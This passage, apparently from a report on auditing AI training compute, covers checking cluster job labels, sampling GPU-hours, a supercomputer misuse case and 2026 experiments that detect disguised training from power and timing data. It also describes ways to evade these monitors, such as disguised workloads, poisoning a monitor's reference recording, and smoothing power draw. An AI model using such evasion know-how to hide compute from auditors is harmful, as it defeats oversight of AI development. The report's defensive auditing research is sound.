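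That score is less impressive than it looks because the miners and the ordinary jobs were not among the 11 benchmarks, so the researchers counted "unknown" as the correct answer for all of them. A classifier that labelled every job "unknown" would have scored perfectly on those two tests. The result suggests that monitoring data can show that a job is not one of the programs on an approved list, but not what the job is. That could still help an auditor when an account should contain only a standard set of evaluation programs, since any unfamiliar job would be worth checking.

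Other researchers have proposed similar tests for auditing. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Log-Based Fingerprinting of HPC Applications*, report more than 99% accuracy in predicting which application a job ran. *Using Malware Detection Techniques* (2024) compares program files by fuzzy hashes, which are similar for similar files, unlike ordinary hashes. If a user suddenly runs quite different programs within one project, they may be doing work outside the project's purpose, or someone may have stolen their login.

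All these methods identify which program ran, but an auditor needs to know what it was used for. The same training software might pretrain a released model one week and run a throwaway experiment the next, and the measurements could look identical.

#### Reading the job's own code

*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool, SchedMate, that comes closer to what an auditor needs. It uses a language model to extract the model's name, the dataset and the number of training steps from a job's source code and launch settings. Another part reads the program's output to follow its progress. On 1,000 artificial logs, half of them full of irrelevant text, SchedMate extracted the time per training step in 84.3% of cases, compared with 59.2% for a language model that read the logs without first filtering them.

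SchedMate predicts how long jobs will take, but an auditor could use the same method to search for jobs that were submitted under an evaluation account but whose code describes training. One GPU could process about 480 jobs an hour, so it would need about a day to process a day's jobs from both of Meta's research clusters.

Wang and colleagues did not test the tool on mislabelled jobs or on code written to mislead a reader. The tool also needs the source code as it stood when the job ran, but Slurm stores at most the batch script.

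### A documented case of misuse

The inspector general's office of the US National Science Foundation (NSF OIG) described a deliberate case in its March 2014 report to Congress. A researcher had used NSF-funded supercomputer time worth more than $150,000 at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests. According to the universities' reports, the researcher had connected remotely, in one case through a mirror site in Europe, and may have tried to conceal the activity.

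NSF OIG learned of the case from reports it received and doesn't say what first alerted the universities, so the case doesn't show that job records alone would have exposed the misuse. The researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and NSF suspended the researcher from receiving awards across the government. The bitcoins later sold at auction, and NSF recovered almost $820,000, according to NSF OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*.

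The universities owned the machines and had strong reason to investigate, but a developer that mislabels its own training runs has no such reason, and its staff may all regard the label as normal. There seems to be no public case of an AI developer mislabelling jobs to lower a model's reported compute, but until recently few outsiders had any reason or right to check.

### Checks within the records

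A job's size is the quickest thing to check. In Kalos, the Shanghai cluster, the average pretraining job used roughly 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job. A 45-day "evaluation" on 2,048 chips, like the misbooked job in the M8 example, would be near the top of any list sorted by GPU-hours. Such a job might have an innocent explanation, since generating synthetic data can also occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The auditor should also add up each label's GPU-hours by week, because many small jobs can use as much compute as one large one.

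The files a job wrote are stronger evidence, especially if a job labelled "evaluation" saved checkpoints. A training checkpoint usually includes the optimiser state, a set of running averages that the program needs to continue training. A job that saved new optimiser states every hour was almost certainly training. If a job wrote one set of weights with no optimiser state, it may only have converted or merged existing weights.

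The decisive evidence about a data-generation job comes from later jobs, so the auditor has to look for its output in the datasets those jobs loaded. A label can be correct when the developer assigns it and wrong a few months later, so developers should recheck their labels when they settle which data and checkpoints went into the released model.

Slurm's fields can expose relabelling. The invented job 481207 has `--wckey=m7` in its submission command. If its WCKey field now contained "eval", somebody must have changed the key after submission. The transaction list may show who changed it and when. A batch of changes in the week before the developer reports its compute would need a good explanation, although staff also correct honest mistakes this way.

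Interviews are most useful for learning what files don't record about a job's purpose, such as whether an experiment contributed anything beyond know-how. Before showing an engineer the label, the auditor should ask what the job was for, what it loaded and what happened to its output. An account is more convincing when two team members give it separately. People forget jobs from 18 months ago, so messages from the time may be better evidence than memory. Mint reports that Anthropic used Slack and other internal documents to measure how much of its research AI leads.

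### How many jobs to inspect

Checking every job this closely would be impractical on a cluster that runs thousands a day, so the auditor has to take a sample. If a share p of the jobs have the wrong label, and the auditor picks n jobs at random, then:

chance of picking at least one mislabelled job = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, the auditor needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 1% of jobs are mislabelled, n is 299. Most of those 299 would be tiny jobs that could hardly affect a model's total.

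Sampling GPU-hours works better than sampling jobs. The auditor numbers every GPU-hour in the records, picks some at random and inspects the job that each one belongs to. Financial auditors do the same with money and call it monetary-unit sampling. If 10% of the GPU-hours belong to mislabelled jobs, 29 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled job. The auditor will often have fewer than 29 jobs to inspect, because several draws can land on the same large job.

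The advantage depends on the mislabelled jobs being large. If they account for 0.1% of GPU-hours, the auditor needs 2,995 draws for the same chance of finding one. This is usually acceptable in a compute audit, because errors that small rarely change whether a model crosses a threshold.

An auditor looking for undercounted training should sample only the jobs that the developer left out of the model's total. The auditor can then base the sample size on the smallest error that would matter. In the M8 example, uncounted jobs would take the model over the European threshold if they used at least 450,000 H100-hours at the 16-bit peak. If all the jobs left out of the total used 3 million H100-hours, the auditor would be looking for mislabelled jobs that made up at least 15% of those hours. Nineteen draws would give a 95% chance of hitting one.

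A single mislabelled job shows that mislabelling occurred but gives a poor estimate of how much. If 3 of 29 draws landed on mislabelled jobs, the best estimate is that about 10% of the hours were mislabelled, but the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. The auditor should probably then inspect all the large jobs and keep sampling the small ones.

These calculations assume that the records list every job, that the auditor samples at random and that inspection always reveals a wrong label. The last assumption is the weakest, because the program's output or the checkpoints may be gone. If inspection exposed only half of the mislabelled jobs, the auditor would need 59 draws instead of 29, assuming the mislabelled hours were spread over many jobs. If a single job held all of them, drawing it again would reveal nothing new, so more draws could not raise the chance of exposing it above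 50%.

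## Experiments that check declared workloads against power and timing measurements

If a job's output and checkpoints are gone, an auditor may still be able to test the job's label against measurements of the chips that ran it. The best measurements come from equipment the developer doesn't control, such as a sensor clamped around a power cable. Researchers tested the idea several times in 2026, mostly on single chips.

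### Why training has a recognisable pattern

Each training step has a forward pass, a backward pass and an optimiser update, which changes the weights. Inference needs only forward passes, first to process the prompt (prefill) and then to generate the answer token by token (decode). Arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode, so even these two stages load the chip differently, while an idle chip draws little current.

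The clearest sign of training is the optimiser update, when the chip draws noticeably less current for a moment before the next step begins. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain the drop.

The chips in a large training run compute together and then exchange results, so their combined power also rises and falls about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Independent inference requests do not produce this pattern.

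Researchers first studied jobs that users were not trying to disguise. In 2022, the MIT Supercloud workload classification challenge invited researchers to identify jobs from a cluster's monitoring data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites earlier work of this kind as showing that machine learning can be distinguished from other computing when nobody disguises it.

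The researchers then tested disguised training. They read nine counters on each GPU, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. The tests covered 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, with up to eight GPUs per run. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The detection rate fell to 43% for the hardest disguise, which was not in the classifier's training data.

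These counters cost nothing to read, but they are read by software on the developer's machine, and a developer with full control of the machine could falsify the readings. They are better suited to a cloud provider watching a customer's jobs. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer needs a separate sensor.

### Telling training from inference on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They took 930 recordings of five seconds each, at about 10 million samples per second. The recordings covered inference and three kinds of training on 17 open-weight language models, plus 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU.

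A random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, first classified each recording as AI work or other work, then classified the AI work as training or inference. It was correct for 97% of recordings of AI models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for labeling every recording "training". Accuracy was still about 95% with 256 times fewer samples, so a slower probe would also work.

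Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. For three of the disguises, a classifier trained on the other three kinds detected at least 99% of the recordings. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, and adding a test aimed at the optimiser update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the researchers report this figure.

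The paper describes this as only a first look at adversarial behaviour, and a developer who kept adjusting a disguise might hide a workload better. The inference recordings covered only prompt reading, not token-by-token generation, which makes up much of a real inference service's work.

### Checking a chip against a declaration

An auditor with a job record may only need to check whether the chip was doing what the record shows, rather than identify its work from scratch. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on one H200 with the same type of probe, recording 23.4 hours of current across 62 runs. All the AI work used a single language model with 168 million parameters.

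The declared work was prefill, decode and idling. Kimpson fitted a model only to recordings of these, with no recordings of training. The model scored each five-second window by how unusual it was. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of a second set of declared recordings exceeded. The monitor checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were over the threshold.

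On the test day, the chip ran 192 episodes of undeclared training during its declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor detected all of the other 188. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds for the 141 episodes that set off a new alarm. In the remaining 47, an alarm was already on when the training began, probably left over from the previous episode.

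The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm came during idling, which made up 8.35 of those hours. The remaining 0.475 hours were decode, and the test day had no prefill.

#### Silent failure

Kimpson got more worrying results when he changed the reference recordings of declared work. When he left idling out of both sets, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an auditor would notice immediately.

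When he left idling out of the first set but kept it in the second, the model scored idling as highly unusual, which pushed up the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work, so from the outside it appeared to be working perfectly.

A developer could cause the same kind of failure by training while the auditor records the reference. In one test, adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings reduced detection of one hidden run to zero. The auditor therefore has to watch the recording session and know what the chip is running throughout.

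Running known training to check that the monitor flags it can expose some monitor failures but not all. This test would have exposed the monitor whose first set lacked idling, which flagged only 0.17% of known training. The monitor with 90 seconds of training in its threshold set still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so the test would have missed its flaw. Kimpson recommends test workloads that resemble declared work as closely as the hidden work might.

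### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, timed a GPU's responses to puzzles instead of using a sensor. They reasoned that a chip busy with other work will respond late. They tested three kinds of calculation and one kind of memory check on Nvidia T4 and H100 chips, assuming that neither the chip nor its host computer could be trusted.

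Replies to the calculation puzzles slowed when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays. For the memory check, the researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and asked for calculations that depended on it. The reply took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data had moved to the host computer's memory. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it displaced some of the test data, and the resulting delay made the model detectable.

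The calculation puzzles use power and slow down legitimate work. The memory check uses little power but occupies most of the chip's memory, so it would work better on a chip that is supposed to be idle than on one serving a large model.

Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would give a wrong answer. The tests detect competing use of the chip but don't show whether that use is training or inference. They also can't check past activity, because an auditor has to send the puzzle to a node during the period being checked. A stored power trace can be compared with old job records.

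### What a measurement can add to a job record

The simplest use of power measurements is to contradict a claim that chips were idle. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of 63 to 96 watts for an idle A100 and gives a figure of about 370 watts for a fully loaded one. Suppose a developer's records show 128 eight-GPU nodes idle for 156 hours, as the altered record of job 102 could have shown. If the chips were idle A100s, they should have drawn at most about 98 kilowatts in total. A reading near 380 kilowatts would show that they had been working, but not what they were working on. This check needs an ordinary power meter, because the Rogowski probe can't measure a steady current.

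Measurements can also contradict a job's label. If a job booked as evaluation shows regular optimiser updates, the auditor has good reason to ask for its code and checkpoints. But evaluation can involve a lot of prompt processing (prefill), which classifiers can mistake for training. Kimpson refitted Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier to their published data and applied it to his own recordings. It caught all three runs of one kind of hidden training but also labelled 100% of declared prefill as training. The version fitted without examples of disguised training flagged only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of the hidden runs completely.

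Even a low false-positive rate produces many false leads when there are many small jobs. Kalos, the Shanghai cluster, ran about 18,600 evaluation jobs in six months. If Rahman and Tajdari's false-positive rate of 3.06% applied to whole jobs, a classifier would wrongly flag about 570 of them. If ten of the 18,600 jobs were actually training models, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. The auditor should start with the largest flagged jobs.

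None of these methods shows which model a job belonged to. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier works on unfamiliar models because it relies on features that different models share. Kimpson's monitor flagged a run that discarded every weight update, so an alarm doesn't prove that the job produced a trained model.

#### Why power doesn't give an exact FLOP count

The energy a chip uses depends on what each operation costs as well as on how many it performs:

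energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

In the A100 measurements by Kimpson and colleagues, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). It depended most on the number format, but also on the values being multiplied. Even if the auditor knows that the declared work was done with 16-bit numbers, each operation could have used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

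That range leaves room for undeclared work. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work used. As a share of the same capacity, the hidden work can be no larger than the smaller of two limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.51 is the least energy a hidden operation can use, in picojoules, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about overhead. The 2 comes from the A100's ability to perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42, so in the worst case a meter could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

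This is a cautious upper bound that perhaps no real program could reach. But the researchers also ran hidden work equal to 41% of capacity while matching the energy use of a run without hidden work. If those shares held across 10,000 A100s for 30 days, which nobody has tested, the hidden work would be between 3.3 × 10²⁴ and 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The upper figure is just below the European threshold.

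The bound falls to 7.1% if the auditor can rerun the declared work on closely matching hardware, knows the original chip's clock speed and memory access pattern, and can assume the hidden work resembles one of two transformer workloads the researchers measured. It falls to 5.9% if the auditor can also rule out the low overhead of a chip with no program loaded. The researchers say no method of observing the clock speed is ready for use. A power reading would also include recomputation, which the European rules exclude.

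### From one chip to a cluster

Kimpson's one false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable, but a cluster accumulates chip-hours quickly. If each of 10,000 chips had its own probe and the same alarm rate:

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms per hour, or about 27,000 per day

This assumes that the cluster's chips idle 95% of the time, as the test chip did. A more realistic inference cluster might have 8,500 chips generating text and 1,500 idle. The table uses Kimpson's separate rates for generating text and idling, with his approximate 95% upper limits.

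| | Chips | Observed alarms per chip-hour | Upper limit per chip-hour | Cluster alarms per hour, observed rate | Cluster alarms per hour, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1,500 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 180 | 900 |
| Generating text | 8,500 | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | about 53,600 |

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from under 180 an hour to over 50,000, mainly because the test included so little decode. Showing with 95% confidence that 10,000 chips would raise at most one false alarm a day would require about 720,000 chip-hours of declared work without any alarm, which is 82 years on one chip or three days on the whole cluster.

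The auditor doesn't have to investigate each alarm separately, because a training run large enough to matter would set off alarms on many chips at once. At the overall rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a group of 2,048 chips would raise about 19 in five minutes, so an auditor could ignore any count below, say, 200. But at the upper limit for text generation, the same group would raise about 1,100 false alarms in five minutes, and this rule would be useless.

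Grouping also works only if false alarms on different chips are mostly independent. A software update or a change in room temperature could make thousands of chips look unusual at the same time. The reference might also need regular updating, because one that Kimpson built from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of decode recorded on other days.

His reference came from the same chip that he monitored. Recording a reference for each of 10,000 chips would take a lot of work, and nobody has shown that one chip's reference works for another. Rahman and Tajdari's results are mildly encouraging, since classifiers trained on one type of data-centre GPU were consistently over 90% accurate on other types. However, Rahman and Tajdari used different measurements from his.

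#### One meter for many chips

A meter on a rack or a whole building would avoid the need for thousands of probes. It would also measure the synchronised power swings of chips working together, which single-chip experiments can't. These swings grow in proportion to the number of chips, while independent fluctuations grow only with its square root. With 10,000 chips, the training pattern would stand out from independent fluctuations about 100 times more clearly than with one.

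Kimpson and colleagues simulated detecting training from meter readings. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their detector found it in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%.

A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day from each meter, because a day has 288 such windows. Combining the evidence from a day's windows reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The most effective disguise tested escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In a small training experiment, the same disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

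All the power traces were simulated, and the researchers had no measurements to check their model of inference against. They warn that bulk evaluation could produce a rhythm like training's, which would make it harder for an auditor to check evaluation labels. Batteries or other equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw could also remove the pattern, and an operator might install it simply to protect the electricity grid.

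A building's power meter gives one combined reading, so it can't show which job caused a given pattern. Meters on individual racks would be easier to compare with the node lists in job records. An auditor would need that detail on a cluster that openly trains models, because a training signal from the building as a whole would be expected. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on several GPUs with an external meter, but they don't yet have the equipment.
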